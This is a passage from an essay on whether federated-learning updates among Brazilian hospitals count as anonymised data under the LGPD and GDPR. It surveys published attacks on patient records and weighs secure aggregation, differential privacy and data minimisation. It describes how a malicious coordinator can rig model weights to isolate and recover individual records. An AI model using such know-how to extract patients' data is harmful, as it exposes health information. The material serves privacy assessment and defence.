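| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% | 0.7% |
| Smartphone motion-sensor records | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% | 2.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The motion-sensor data are the most similar to health records, because each record is a row of numbers. A small clinic that trained on 64 such rows and sent one gradient would have exposed all of them.

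The experiment differs from the Dutch study in ways that make the attack easier. The participant sent a gradient from one batch after a single step, whereas the Dutch sites sent the result of hundreds or thousands of steps. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave multiple local steps to future work. They also attacked an untrained network with random weights, which corresponds only to the first round of training. The attack can recover at most one record per neuron. A network the size of the Dutch model, with about 500 weights and twelve inputs, can have at most 38 neurons in its first layer, since each needs twelve weights and a bias. One gradient from that model could therefore reveal only a few dozen people's records.

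However, the experiment provides strong evidence on cost, which matters when judging whether reconstruction takes only reasonable efforts. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi ran it on a desktop processor and a single consumer graphics card, and they have published the code. Where a project does resemble their set-up, the company could hardly argue that reconstruction would be too expensive or would need unusual technology.

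It also shows how quickly these attacks are improving. An earlier attack that needed only one round recovered about half of a batch of 100, even though its coordinator had tampered with the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's coordinator recovered nearly all of a batch of 128 photographs without tampering. *SPEAR++*, which also assumes a coordinator that only observes, reports that its attack still works after several local steps. But *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks of that family need a batch smaller than the number of inputs, which for a model with twelve predictors means fewer than twelve patients.

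### The sepsis study

Few attack experiments use real patient tables. *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports one using data from 648 adults who had abdominal surgery at three large Chinese hospitals between 2014 and 2020. The models were trained to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from 27 clinical features. The federated model scored 0.89 on a measure much like the C-statistic, against 0.90 for a model trained on the pooled records.

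Tian and colleagues then simulated an attacker who had taken over the server and tried to rebuild patients' data from the parameters the hospitals had sent. They report a mean absolute error of 0.2264 and a root mean square error of 0.4018. They conclude from this that attackers cannot reconstruct the original data and that the framework strictly complies with the rules on medical privacy.

These figures don't support the conclusion. According to the paper's formula, the error compares each patient's predicted probability of sepsis with whether the patient had sepsis. It doesn't cover inputs such as age or laboratory results. Tian and colleagues add that the rebuilt clinical features were also inaccurate, but they give no figures.

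An average error of 0.23 is also not large. Guessing "no sepsis" for every patient would give an error of 0.34 on the training patients, about 34% of whom had sepsis, and 0.29 on the test patients. If the simulated attacker really obtained these probabilities from the parameters alone, the attack revealed something about who had sepsis.

The figure may measure the quality of the model's predictions rather than reconstruction. A model that predicts sepsis fairly well will produce probabilities fairly close to the truth when run on the patients' real records. When Tian and colleagues added strong noise, the error rose to 0.63 and the model's own score fell from 0.89 to 0.64, as one would expect if both numbers mainly reflected prediction quality.

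Tian and colleagues also judge the rebuilt data by whether a doctor could use them for clinical decisions, which is the wrong standard for anonymity. A reconstruction with slightly wrong laboratory values would be useless for treatment but might still let a neighbour or employer recognise the patient.

A Brazilian regulator can therefore learn little from the study about reasonable efforts. To be informative, it would have had to report how many patients' features the attacker recovered and how accurately, how the attacker knew which recovered features were correct, and how much time and computing the attack took.

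### A coordinator that alters the model

Averaging protects patients much less when the coordinator chooses the weights to defeat it. In a simplified version of Diana and colleagues' attack, the coordinator sets one neuron to respond only to patients over 50 and another only to patients over 53. It rescales the two neurons' gradients and subtracts one from the other to isolate the contribution of patients aged 51 to 53. If there is only one such patient, the coordinator can recover that patient's record by division. If there are several, it sends out more closely spaced thresholds in the next round. The real attack sorts patients by a random combination of all the inputs, because two patients often share an age but rarely have the same value for the whole combination.

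Diana and colleagues' main experiment used census income records. One participant held 2,048 records and sent one gradient per round, calculated on all of them at once. The coordinator recovered every record within 11 rounds and could confirm one round later that all of them were genuine. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), which presents the same group's earlier attack, reports perfect reconstruction of batches of up to 4,096 records.

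Confirming that a recovered record is genuine matters more for tables than for pictures. A blurred photograph is visibly wrong, but a false record of a 34-year-old with a glucose of 250 looks like a possible patient. After four rounds, the earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 genuine census records along with about 430 false ones, with no way for the attacker to tell them apart. In a legal dispute, a company could argue with some justification that such a list identifies nobody reliably. Diana and colleagues' method produced no false records in this experiment, which removes that defence.

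The five-hospital project's twenty rounds would give the coordinator enough time, but the size of the model would be a greater obstacle. Diana and colleagues' network had 1,000 neurons in its first layer, and the number of neurons limits how many thresholds a coordinator can test in each round. With at most 38, a coordinator could isolate only a small part of Hospital C's 5,000 patients in twenty rounds. But the company designs the model, and the hospitals should ask why if it proposes a much larger network than the task needs.

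Hospitals might also notice the tampering. Valadi and colleagues cite research in which participants detected rigged models by inspecting them. Diana and colleagues, however, say their attacker can choose realistic-looking weights. A hospital that runs the software it receives without inspecting the model would probably not notice it had been tampered with.

Text is also vulnerable. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) simulates a malicious server that inserts a small extra layer where the model turns words into numbers. The server recovers the numbers for each word from that layer's gradients, then looks them up to obtain the patient's text. Accuracy fell as batches grew from 64 to 256 pieces of text, but the reconstructions still carried information. The paper presents this as a worst case. It uses public collections of reports, which lack identifiers such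 as those in a hospital's own files.

Experiments with a malicious coordinator show what is technically possible for a party that already controls the server, and that the attack can require few resources. They don't show that a company is likely to attempt it. That limitation would matter a good deal under the GDPR, whose test covers the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. It would matter less under Bioni's reading of the LGPD, in which a company's own abilities count, although a court would still have to decide whether a company's "own means" include an ability that it could use only by deceiving the hospitals.

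### Finding out who was in the data

Membership inference works because models usually fit the records they trained on slightly better than new ones. An attacker who has a person's record runs it through the model and checks whether the prediction is unusually good. A coordinator can do better than an outsider because it can compare the record with each hospital's updates in each round. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* sets up this kind of attack against a model that turns MRI scans into CT images. The attacker uses the gradients from each centre to decide whether a particular pair of scans was in any centre's training set.

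The advantage should be small for the five-hospital model. With 500 weights trained on 100,000 patients, the model can adapt only slightly to any one patient, and it would fit a typical patient well whether or not it had trained on that person's data. The AEPD briefing names membership inference as a risk but gives no success rates for the attack.

Knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis when everyone in the data had the same disease. At the smallest hospital in the sepsis study, all 24 training records came from patients with sepsis. A larger hospital could avoid this by including patients without the disease, but a project on a rare disease may have no other patients to include.

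Most of the effort in membership inference goes into getting the person's record. An insurer or employer may already have much of it, and running the model on it takes seconds. But the result is usually a probability, and the LGPD doesn't specify how sure an attacker must be before a link to a person counts. An attack that raised the estimated probability that someone was in the training data from 5% to 6% would be weak evidence that the data are personal. One that was right nine times out of ten for patients of a 24-person site would be much stronger evidence.

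### Getting data out of the finished model

The briefing's example of extraction is a large language model that repeats personal information about a public figure when asked. A network with 500 weights that returns one risk score cannot repeat information in this way, and its training data contain 1.2 million measurements, far more than 500 weights could store. A model trained on free text, such as doctors' notes, would need a much more careful test.

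An input for a rare disease can reveal a patient's diagnosis even in the trained model. Suppose only one of the 100,000 patients had the disease, and the weight for that input started at zero in a logistic regression. The weight then ends up above zero if the patient had heart disease and below zero if not, and averaging across hospitals cannot change its sign. If the published study mentioned that it included one such patient, a reader who knew of somebody with the disease in that city could look up the weight to learn whether that person had heart disease. This requires no computing, and the company could prevent it by removing the input before training.

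### How far the evidence justifies alarm

For projects like the Dutch one, the experiments support the AEPD briefing's view that reconstruction is difficult and works for only a fraction of the training data. The briefing, which states that it is not a policy position of the Supervisor, adds that the difficulty depends on the set-up. Large batches, many local steps and a small model each make reconstruction harder, and no experiment described here recovers patient records with twelve predictors under all three conditions.

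Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found that their attack recovered atypical records first, because these activate neurons that other records do not. In a hospital, these records would belong to patients such as a 30-year-old with severe kidney disease, who are also the easiest to recognise. The LGPD protects each person, so an update that exposes only three such patients out of 5,000 may still contain personal data about those three.

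Small hospitals lose most of the protection that comes from combining many patients' records in one update. The 24 records at the smallest sepsis hospital would fit into a single batch, well below the batch size of 64 at which Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered every motion-sensor record. If that hospital sent one gradient per round from a network with a wide first layer, each patient's record would be mixed with very few others. Many local steps might still protect the patients, but the project would have to test that.

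In 2022 and 2023, Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, assessed a federated learning project in which two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. IMY concluded that either provider could obtain personal data from the other's model by membership inference or model inversion, which it called "possible, albeit cumbersome". It therefore considered that exchanging models would disclose personal data, but warned against applying this conclusion to other forms of federated learning. The English summary of its decision does not mention any attempt to attack the providers' model.

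According to Valadi and colleagues, the providers did not extend the project after this review, despite its promise for patients. They add that the Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that each project assesses its own risks. In Brazil, describing the effort as "cumbersome" would leave open whether it was still reasonable, and that could not be decided from IMY's reasoning without an estimate of the time and cost.

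The five hospitals could produce such an estimate before they train on real patients. The company could invent 5,000 patients with a realistic spread of ages and blood pressures, train on them with the planned batch size and number of steps, and run the published attacks on the resulting update. Because the patients are invented, a successful attack would not undo the anonymisation of any real patient's data. The company should include a few invented patients with rare combinations of values, and repeat the test at the size of the smallest hospital, where the attacks are most likely to work.

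## Whether secure aggregation and differential privacy make updates anonymous

If the published attacks recovered some of the invented patients, the hospitals could change what they send instead of giving up the project. Secure aggregation would hide each hospital's update, and differential privacy would add noise to obscure each patient's influence. Using one does not provide the protection of the other.

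### Masks that cancel out

Suppose three hospitals, X, Y and Z, have updates of 3, 5 and 10 for one weight. Before sending anything, each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | +7 (shared with Y), −4 (shared with Z) | 6 |
| Y | 5 | −7 (shared with X), +2 (shared with Z) | 0 |
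| Z | 10 | +4 (shared with X), −2 (shared with Y) | 12 |
| Total | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The company adds 6, 0 and 12 and gets 18, the true total. It can't tell whether Y's update was 5 or 50, because other masks would have produced the same 0. Real systems draw the masks from a very large range and wrap around, like a clock, so that the company can't learn anything even from the size of a masked number. If the hospitals want an average weighted by number of records, each multiplies its update by its own number before masking, and the company divides the total by the combined number.

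The masks cancel only if every hospital's number arrives. If Z's connection fails, the company adds 6 and 0 and gets 6, although X's and Y's updates add up to 8. Practical systems therefore need a way for the remaining hospitals to remove the masks they shared with Z.

Legally, a masked number resembles an encrypted message to which somebody else holds the key. The company could recover Z's true value of 10 from the masked 12 only if both X and Y disclosed the masks they shared with Z (12 − 4 + 2 = 10). Under the GDPR, a regulator would consider whether the company was reasonably likely to obtain those masks. Under Bioni's reading of the LGPD, neither the company nor an outsider has means of its own to remove them. There is therefore a good argument that the individual messages are anonymised data in the company's hands.

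Secure aggregation does not hide the total from the company, which needs it to build the model. Suppose only one patient across the five hospitals has a certain rare disease, and the model has an input for it. The other four hospitals contribute zero to that entry, so the total equals the fifth hospital's number. The company no longer knows which hospital treated the patient, but it learns the same thing about the patient's heart disease as it would without secure aggregation. Secure aggregation also leaves the finished model unchanged, so anyone who could extract information from that model could still do so.

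With only two participants, secure aggregation hides the updates from the company but not from the other hospital. If hospitals X and Y train alone and their updates total 8, Y can subtract its own 5 to get X's 3. If one of the two hospitals also ran the server, the masks would provide no protection. A larger federation is safer, but with five Brazilian hospitals, the other four could still work out Hospital C's update by pooling their own.

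### Limiting one patient's influence

Differential privacy protects the total as well as its parts. Tertulino and Alencar (2026), in *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction*, give the usual definition. A randomised procedure $M$, such as training with noise, is differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2) \in S] + \delta$$

for every pair of data sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record, and for every set $S$ of possible results. In words, adding or removing one patient can make any result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times more likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$ for cases in which the limit fails. The allowance should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

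A hospital meets the definition by clipping and then adding noise. The patient aged 52 with a blood glucose of 180 had gradients of −20.8 for age, −72 for glucose and −0.4 for the bias. Their combined length is about 75 (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the hospital caps the length at 1, it divides all three numbers by 75 and gets −0.278, −0.961 and −0.005.

Clipping alone does not hide a patient's data, because dividing −0.278 by −0.005 (using the unrounded values) still gives an age of 52. But clipping ensures that no patient can shift the sum by more than 1, so the hospital knows how much noise it needs to cover anyone's contribution.

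Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the random draws are +0.5 for age, −0.2 for glucose and +0.7 for the bias. The three numbers become 0.222, −1.161 and 0.695. Dividing the first two by the third now gives an age of 0.3 and a glucose of −1.7.

The hospital adds the noise once to each batch's sum. In a batch of 32 patients, the noise in the average is only about 0.03 per weight, and over many batches it partly cancels while the real pattern accumulates. Small hospitals lose more accuracy. If each hospital used all its records at once, the same noise would distort Hospital C's average eight times as much as the public hospital's, because C has 5,000 patients and the public hospital has 40,000.

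Every use of a record also consumes some of the privacy budget. The Dutch schedule uses each record 2,000 times, which suits a system without noise but would consume a great deal of the budget in one with it. To keep epsilon small, a project would have to train for less time, add more noise or find more patients.

### Who is protected, and who adds the noise

The two data sets in the definition can differ by one patient or by a whole hospital, and an epsilon means little unless we know which. Under patient-level protection, the results look much the same whether or not a particular patient's record was included, and under hospital-level protection, whether or not Hospital C took part.

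Differential privacy that protects a hospital also gives its patients some protection, though less than the stated epsilon suggests. If the hospital caps the norm of its whole update at 1, removing the hospital changes the sum by at most 1. But altering one patient's record could in principle reverse the update's direction, which would change the sum by up to 2.

The LGPD protects people, and one person can have records at several hospitals. If the public hospital and Hospital C each guaranteed an epsilon of 1 per record, a patient with one record at each would have a weaker guarantee, an epsilon of 2. The hospitals could correct for this only if they knew which patients they shared.

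If the company adds the noise after receiving the updates, the noise protects patients from clinics that buy the model but doesn't make the updates on the company's server any less personal. If each hospital adds enough noise to protect its own update, nobody has to trust the company, but the average of the five updates contains more noise than necessary.

Combining the two protections is a compromise in which each hospital adds only part of the noise. To give the total noise a standard deviation of 1, each of the five hospitals can add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45, because the squares of independent standard deviations add up. Secure aggregation keeps the company from seeing the individual updates, which carry only that smaller amount. This is the best technical argument for using both protections, but it depends on the hospitals being honest with each other. Hospital C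 would be left with only 0.45 if the other four colluded and subtracted their own noise.

### What epsilon means for one person

Suppose an insurer thinks there is an even chance that a customer's record was in the training data. Under the definition, seeing the result can multiply the insurer's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Starting from even odds and ignoring $\delta$, the insurer's certainty can therefore rise no higher than

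$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

An epsilon of 1 gives 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. The table also shows an insurer who starts with a 5% suspicion.

| Epsilon | Odds multiply by at most | Certainty starting from 50% | Certainty starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 13% |
| 2.2 | 9 | 90% | 32% |
| 4.2 | 67 | 98.5% | 78% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.4% |
| 13.4 | about 660,000 | 99.9998% | 99.997% |

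These are upper limits for the worst case, in which the attacker knows everything except whether this one record was included. Most real attackers would learn far less. A similar limit applies to any other guess that depends on the patient's record, such as whether it contains a diabetes diagnosis.

At an epsilon of 1, the ceiling on an attacker's confidence would reassure most people. At 4.2, the guarantee no longer rules out near-certainty, and at 13.4 it rules out practically nothing. The noise may still defeat every attack tried so far, but a hospital would have to show that by testing, because epsilon values this high don't prove it.

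### The five heart-disease data sets

Tertulino and colleagues tested differential privacy on five public data sets, each standing in for a hospital. The data sets hold 5,158 records, including 4,238 from the Framingham study in Massachusetts and only 123 from Switzerland. The model is a network that uses 13 measurements to classify patients as high or low risk. In each of 100 rounds, every hospital made five passes over its records, capped the length of its update at 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The server kept a running average of past updates so that the noise would partly cancel.

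The researchers trained the model on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital had been the test site (leave-one-institution-out testing). They report an epsilon of about 4.2, an AUC of 0.96 (a measure much like the C-statistic) and an F1 score of 79.2%. F1 combines the share of high-risk patients that the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Without noise, the F1 score was 79.5%, so the noise seems to have lowered it by 0.3 percentage points. Even at an epsilon of 1.2, the score was 78.1%.

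If these results held, the five hospitals in the example could have strong protection almost free. Several of the figures do not withstand checking.

The epsilon is the most important for the legal argument. Tertulino and colleagues review the usual method of clipping each patient's gradient, but their own system clips each hospital's finished update, so the figure of 4.2 refers to a hospital. They write that patients' own protection comes mainly from keeping the records local, which is the engineers' original argument again. They state the noise, the cap and the number of rounds, but not $\delta$ or the sampling rate (the share of hospitals that take part in each round). For a hospital that takes part in all $T$ rounds with noise $\sigma$, a standard formula gives a valid budget of

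$$\varepsilon = \frac{T}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

With 100 rounds, noise of 0.8 and a $\delta$ of one in 100,000, the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of 78 + 60 = 138. More exact methods give about 130. If secure aggregation let the server see only the sum of five equally weighted updates, the formula would still give about 42.

A much lower epsilon is possible when each participant joins only a small random share of the rounds, because an attacker then can't be sure who took part. This is common in systems with millions of phones, but Tertulino and colleagues do not say that their hospitals skipped rounds. They have published their code, so someone could work out how they reached an epsilon of 4.2. A regulator shouldn't rely on that figure until someone has done so.

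The tiny loss of accuracy is also hard to explain. The network has about 3,000 weights, and adding noise of 0.8 to each gives a noise vector with a length of about 44, while the length of each update is capped at 1. Averaging across five hospitals and over past rounds could reduce the noise to about 4 or 5, which is still several times the largest possible update.

Some of the accuracy figures in Tertulino and colleagues' paper contradict each other. In the Swiss data, 94% of patients count as high-risk, and the model reportedly found 77.4% of them. Even if it classified every low-risk patient correctly, its accuracy would be about 79%, but the paper reports 90.2%. The figures for the Long Beach hospital have the same problem. The paper also gives 79.2% as both the score on test patients from all five hospitals and the average over the leave-one-out tests, which measure different things.

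The earlier study by Tertulino and Alencar is easier to assess, because it used patient-level protection and reported all the inputs to the epsilon calculation. They generated 30,000 synthetic patient records, divided them among five hospitals and clipped each patient's gradient in batches of 32. Each hospital took 93,750 noisy steps with noise of 1 and a $\delta$ of one in 100,000. Epsilon came to about 13.4, which is plausible for those inputs. The F1 score fell from 0.84 to 0.78, a loss twenty times as large as on the real data.

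Tertulino and Alencar defend an epsilon of 13.4 as "utility-prioritized" and suitable for hospitals that trust each other. They also say that it prevents reconstruction attacks, but an epsilon this large can't guarantee that by itself. A convincing case would have to include tests of those attacks.

### What the protections cost

A study using Swedish registry data gives a better idea of the drawbacks. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a heart attack or heart failure within four years. They divided the records of 660,427 people among four county data sets and trained the models for 250 rounds.

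They used homomorphic encryption instead of masks, which lets the server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. The hospitals then decrypt the result. This serves the same purpose as secure aggregation, but if all the hospitals hold the same decryption key, any one of them could expose everyone's updates by giving the key to the company. With pairwise masks, the company could expose one hospital's update only if all the other hospitals cooperated.

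| Neural network with 66 weights | AUC | Share of future patients found | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 0.680 | 18.4% | 10 h 29 min |
| Homomorphic encryption | 0.686 | 19.0% | 17 h 42 min |
| Noise | 0.657 | 7.9% | 17 h 25 min |

Encryption did not reduce the model's accuracy. Noise lowered the AUC by only 0.023, but the model then found fewer than half as many of the people who later fell ill, with about the same number of false alarms. A clinic would care more about those missed patients than about the AUC. A simpler model, logistic regression with 11 weights, did even worse with noise, finding only 1.8% of future patients, compared with 20.4% without it.

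Cryptography probably accounts for little of the extra seven hours. Encrypting and decrypting an update took about 0.02 seconds per round, and the version with noise, which encrypts nothing, was almost as slow. With logistic regression, all three versions took about 19 minutes. *Anonymizing Data for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Choudhury, Gkoulalas-Divanis et al., 2020) describes secure sums as computationally demanding in practice, but for a model with a few hundred weights, computation time no longer seems a good reason to avoid them.

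Sharma and colleagues conclude that encryption was the more practical choice for them. That is reasonable if the concern is a curious server, but encryption doesn't replace noise, because the decrypted model can reveal as much as it would have without encryption. Their noise settings are also poor evidence for a legal threshold, because they set epsilon to 1 for the neural network and 10,000 for logistic regression, and report no total epsilon for the 250 rounds.

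### Noise without a budget

*Avaliação da Privacidade Diferencial Aplicada ao Aprendizado Federado*, by Manhães, Ferreira and colleagues at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ), tests the noise with attacks instead of calculating epsilon. They argue that theoretical budgets are too pessimistic and reveal little about how exposed a particular participant is. One team added noise to the model each participant sent, and another tried to reconstruct that participant's training images.

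Five simulated participants trained a small network on handwritten digits for 50 rounds. The attackers used model inversion, which looks for an input that the model classifies with high confidence, for example as a 9. The resulting digits were recognisable without noise and with noise up to about 0.02, but became fragmented as it approached 0.05. Over 30 repetitions, the model's accuracy did not fall significantly until the noise reached 0.07, so the team recommends 0.05 or 0.06.

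This test is closer to what a lawyer needs under the LGPD than an epsilon, because it measures what somebody could do. But the attack produces a typical 9 rather than the 9 that a particular person wrote, and the team scored each result against whichever of the participant's real images it resembled most. For patient records, the equivalent would be a profile of the average heart patient. The experiment doesn't include attacks that recover individual records from gradients. Manhães and colleagues also don't describe clipping, which caps each contribution. Without that cap, the noise doesn't guarantee any finite epsilon, so the method is not differential privacy in the strict sense.

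Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, add more noise for hospitals whose patients are easier to re-identify. They first make every hospital's table 5-anonymous, so that each patient shares age band, year and cancer type with at least four others, and then estimate the re-identification risk in each hospital's data. Adjusting the noise this way suits a law that judges risk case by case. A hospital like C, with unusual patients, would get the most protection.

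The experiment used 50,000 synthetic cancer records, divided by country among ten participants. The average error in predicting cancer severity rose from 0.578 without noise to 0.847 with uniform noise and 0.836 with personalised noise. The difference of 0.011 between the two kinds of noise is too small to matter, because results varied by about 0.27 from run to run. The experiment was also a weak test of personalisation, because the estimated risk was only 4% higher for the riskiest country than for the safest.

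Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García leave the calculation of epsilon to future work. For their uniform noise over five rounds, the standard formula gives an epsilon of more than 1,000 at the level of a hospital. That is too high to provide a meaningful guarantee, yet the noise raised the error by almost half. Their method also relies on a trusted server that adds the noise after receiving the updates, so a for-profit company running the server would hold every update unprotected.

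### Two meanings of anonymous

Under the LGPD, data are either anonymised or personal, and their classification can change with who holds them, what re-identification would cost and when the assessment is made. Differential privacy gives a degree of protection that does not depend on an attacker's knowledge or budget, or on later advances in technology.

Data can therefore be anonymous in law without a mathematical guarantee of privacy. If the public hospital published the exact average blood pressure of its 40,000 patients, no one could identify a patient from it with reasonable effort. But publishing it has no finite epsilon, because an attacker who knew 39,999 of the readings could work out the last one.

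An update with a patient-level epsilon of 13.4 is differentially private, but it would still be personal data under Article 12 of the LGPD if an attacker could recover a patient's record from it with little effort.

When epsilon is small, the mathematical guarantee has advantages over the legal test. The company wouldn't need to reassess stored updates every time attacks improved. The guarantee would also cover both what the company could do by its own means and what outsiders could do, so a dispute over how to read Article 12 would matter much less.

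Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, tried to connect the two meanings through the GDPR's idea of singling a person out. They define an attack in which someone uses released information to write a description that fits exactly one record in the data.

A description that fits one person in 5,000 will match exactly one of Hospital C's 5,000 patients about 37% of the time, even if the attacker has seen nothing. Because such matches can happen by luck, an attack counts only when the description is so narrow that a guess would almost never single out one patient.

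K-anonymity fails this standard. Suppose a 5-anonymous table groups five women who share an age band and narrow ranges of cholesterol and kidney function. The attacker adds to this description an arbitrary condition that about a fifth of people meet, such as a birthday in a certain part of the year. The combined description matches exactly one of the five women about 41% of the time, although it matches hardly anybody in the general population.

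Differential privacy prevents such attacks only when the privacy budget, epsilon, is modest, because it limits an attacker's chance of success to about $e^{\varepsilon}$ times that of a blind guess. If a blind guess would succeed once in a million attempts, the limit is 67 in a million at an epsilon of 4.2, but 66% at 13.4.

The Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of European regulators, concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, whereas differential privacy "may not". The ANPD's draft guide also uses k-anonymity as its example of a risk measure. Choudhury and colleagues preferred k-anonymity and related methods for federated learning, partly because regulators already accept them and partly because the same epsilon gives different protection in different data sets. They are right that epsilon is hard to explain to a court, but Cohen and Nissim's result suggests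 that the regulators accepted the weaker guarantee.

Preventing singling out is not enough to make data anonymous. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes passing Cohen and Nissim's test as necessary for anonymisation but, by design, not sufficient. A method that passes might still let somebody infer a patient's diagnosis. The hospitals could use the result to answer an objection to differential privacy, but it wouldn't show that their updates fall outside the LGPD.

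### Whether a regulator has accepted an epsilon

Neither the EDPB nor the ANPD appears to have accepted any value of epsilon as making data anonymous. In the engineering literature, Tertulino and Alencar cite values of about 8 for Apple's keyboard and 17.14 for the 2020 United States census. Apple and the Census Bureau chose those values for their own purposes, so they don't show that a data protection authority would consider the data anonymous.

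The latest European guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July as a draft for consultation. It accepts that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version will replace the Working Party's 2014 opinion, the source of the view that Cohen and Nissim disputed. But as digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* points out, the draft doesn't specify when to use differential privacy or any other technique, and leaves much to case-by-case assessment.

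The draft's approach favours secure aggregation more than noise. If anonymity depends on what each party holds, masks that hide Hospital C's update from the company can directly change the company's legal position. Noise changes that position only if somebody shows that the remaining risk is low enough, and nobody has set a numerical threshold for that.

In Brazil, organisations have even less guidance. The Prefeitura do Rio's *Relatorio do GT 4 tecnicas de anonimizacao 2025* (2026), a working-group report for the city government, describes a regulatory vacuum that leaves the city either spending too much to protect data that are not personal or giving personal data too little protection. The report recommends documenting every choice of technique so that auditors can follow it, which would be sensible for the five hospitals too.

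The ANPD can set anonymisation standards under Article 12, and could publish a limit for epsilon. It would also have to specify whether the limit protects a patient or a hospital, the value of $\delta$, the total number of rounds covered and who adds the noise. Otherwise a project could meet a limit of 5 by reporting an epsilon of 4.2, as Tertulino and colleagues do, even though the standard formula gives 138 for the noise they describe.

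## Whether keeping records local counts as using the minimum of data

Even if secure aggregation and noise kept the company from learning anything about a patient, each hospital could still train on far more of every record than the model needs. The LGPD's necessity principle, which the GDPR calls data minimisation, covers that use. Engineers often assume that federated learning meets the principle because the records do not move. Tertulino and Almeida (2025), who designed a system that recommends exercises to students, write in *Privacy-Preserving Personalization in Education* that keeping the answers on students' own devices "implements the principle of necessity".

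The data minimisation rules in Brazil's LGPD and the EU's GDPR do not depend on where the data are. Article 6 of the LGPD, in the compiled text published by the Presidency of the Republic, limits processing to the minimum necessary for its purposes and requires the data to be pertinent, proportional and not excessive. Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary. The United Kingdom kept that wording, and its regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to work out the minimum they need and hold "that much information, but no more".

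Keeping records local does help meet the requirement to use the minimum of data, because transmission is a form of processing. If the hospitals can train the model without copying the records, copying them exceeds the minimum. The AEPD briefing credits federated learning with this benefit, but notes in a footnote that the method does not affect how much training data each participant uses locally. Each hospital therefore also has to justify the data it uses for local training.

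### Thirteen attributes or the whole record

The five hospitals' model has twelve predictors, and training also requires the outcome (whether and when the patient fell ill), for a total of thirteen attributes. Suppose the company's software read all 200 attributes in each hospital's files, including psychiatric diagnoses, HIV status, religion and home address, and relied on training to determine which ones improve the predictions. The hospitals would be processing 20 million values when 1.3 million would do, and all five would probably breach the necessity principle, even if engineers called the project minimal because no record left a hospital.

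The extra attributes would also make every update the company receives much longer, because a first layer of 20 neurons has 260 weights with twelve inputs and 4,000 with 199. Some reconstruction attacks work only when a batch has fewer patients than the model has inputs. With 199 inputs, these attacks could work on batches of up to 198 patients, instead of 11.

To find the minimum, the hospitals could remove attributes one at a time and measure how much worse the model predicts. HIV infection raises the risk of heart disease, so HIV status is pertinent. But if including it raised the C-statistic only from 0.787 to 0.788, its use would be hard to defend as proportional, because a patient could lose a job if it were revealed. The hospitals could also use age in years instead of date of birth. Each hospital should extract only the chosen columns before training, because giving the software access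 to the rest is itself processing.

Tertulino (2025), in *Centralized vs. Federated Learning for Educational Data Mining*, used 11 of the 153 variables in SAEB, Brazil's national school assessment. This selection reduced the data in the legal sense, but it would have done so equally in a central database. One of the 11 variables was race, and Tertulino did not test whether the model needed it. The five most influential features in the central model came from questions about family income, books at home and the parents' education.

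Education is not on the LGPD's list of sensitive data, although Tertulino calls student data "inherently sensitive". Test scores and family income are ordinary personal data, which can be processed on more legal grounds than sensitive data. Race is on the list of sensitive data. Anyone who processes children's data must also act in the children's best interest. The necessity principle applies to all of this data, sensitive or not.

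Tertulino and Almeida found that their system transmitted more data than it needed, even though it kept every answer on the student's device. Their model included a profile of 32 numbers for each of 1,159 students, which only that student's device could train. The profile was the most identifying part of what each device sent, and secure aggregation could not hide it because no other student's update changed it. Removing the profiles left the federated model's AUC at 0.777.

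Federated learning can even lead a participant to collect more data, because the usual method requires all participants to hold the same attributes. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Finterai* reports on a supervised trial with a start-up that wanted banks to jointly train an anti-money-laundering model. Banks must collect more data about higher-risk customers, so a standard list of attributes could require a bank to hold data it would not otherwise need. The authority advised designing the system so that banks could wait to obtain personal data until they were sure they would use it.

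That advice is not binding even in Norway, but Hospital C could face the same problem if it doesn't routinely measure the two kidney values in the model. It would have trouble justifying kidney tests on 5,000 patients just to join. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, avoided this by choosing 22 predictors that all 21 of their Brazilian hospitals already collected.

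### How many patients the model needs

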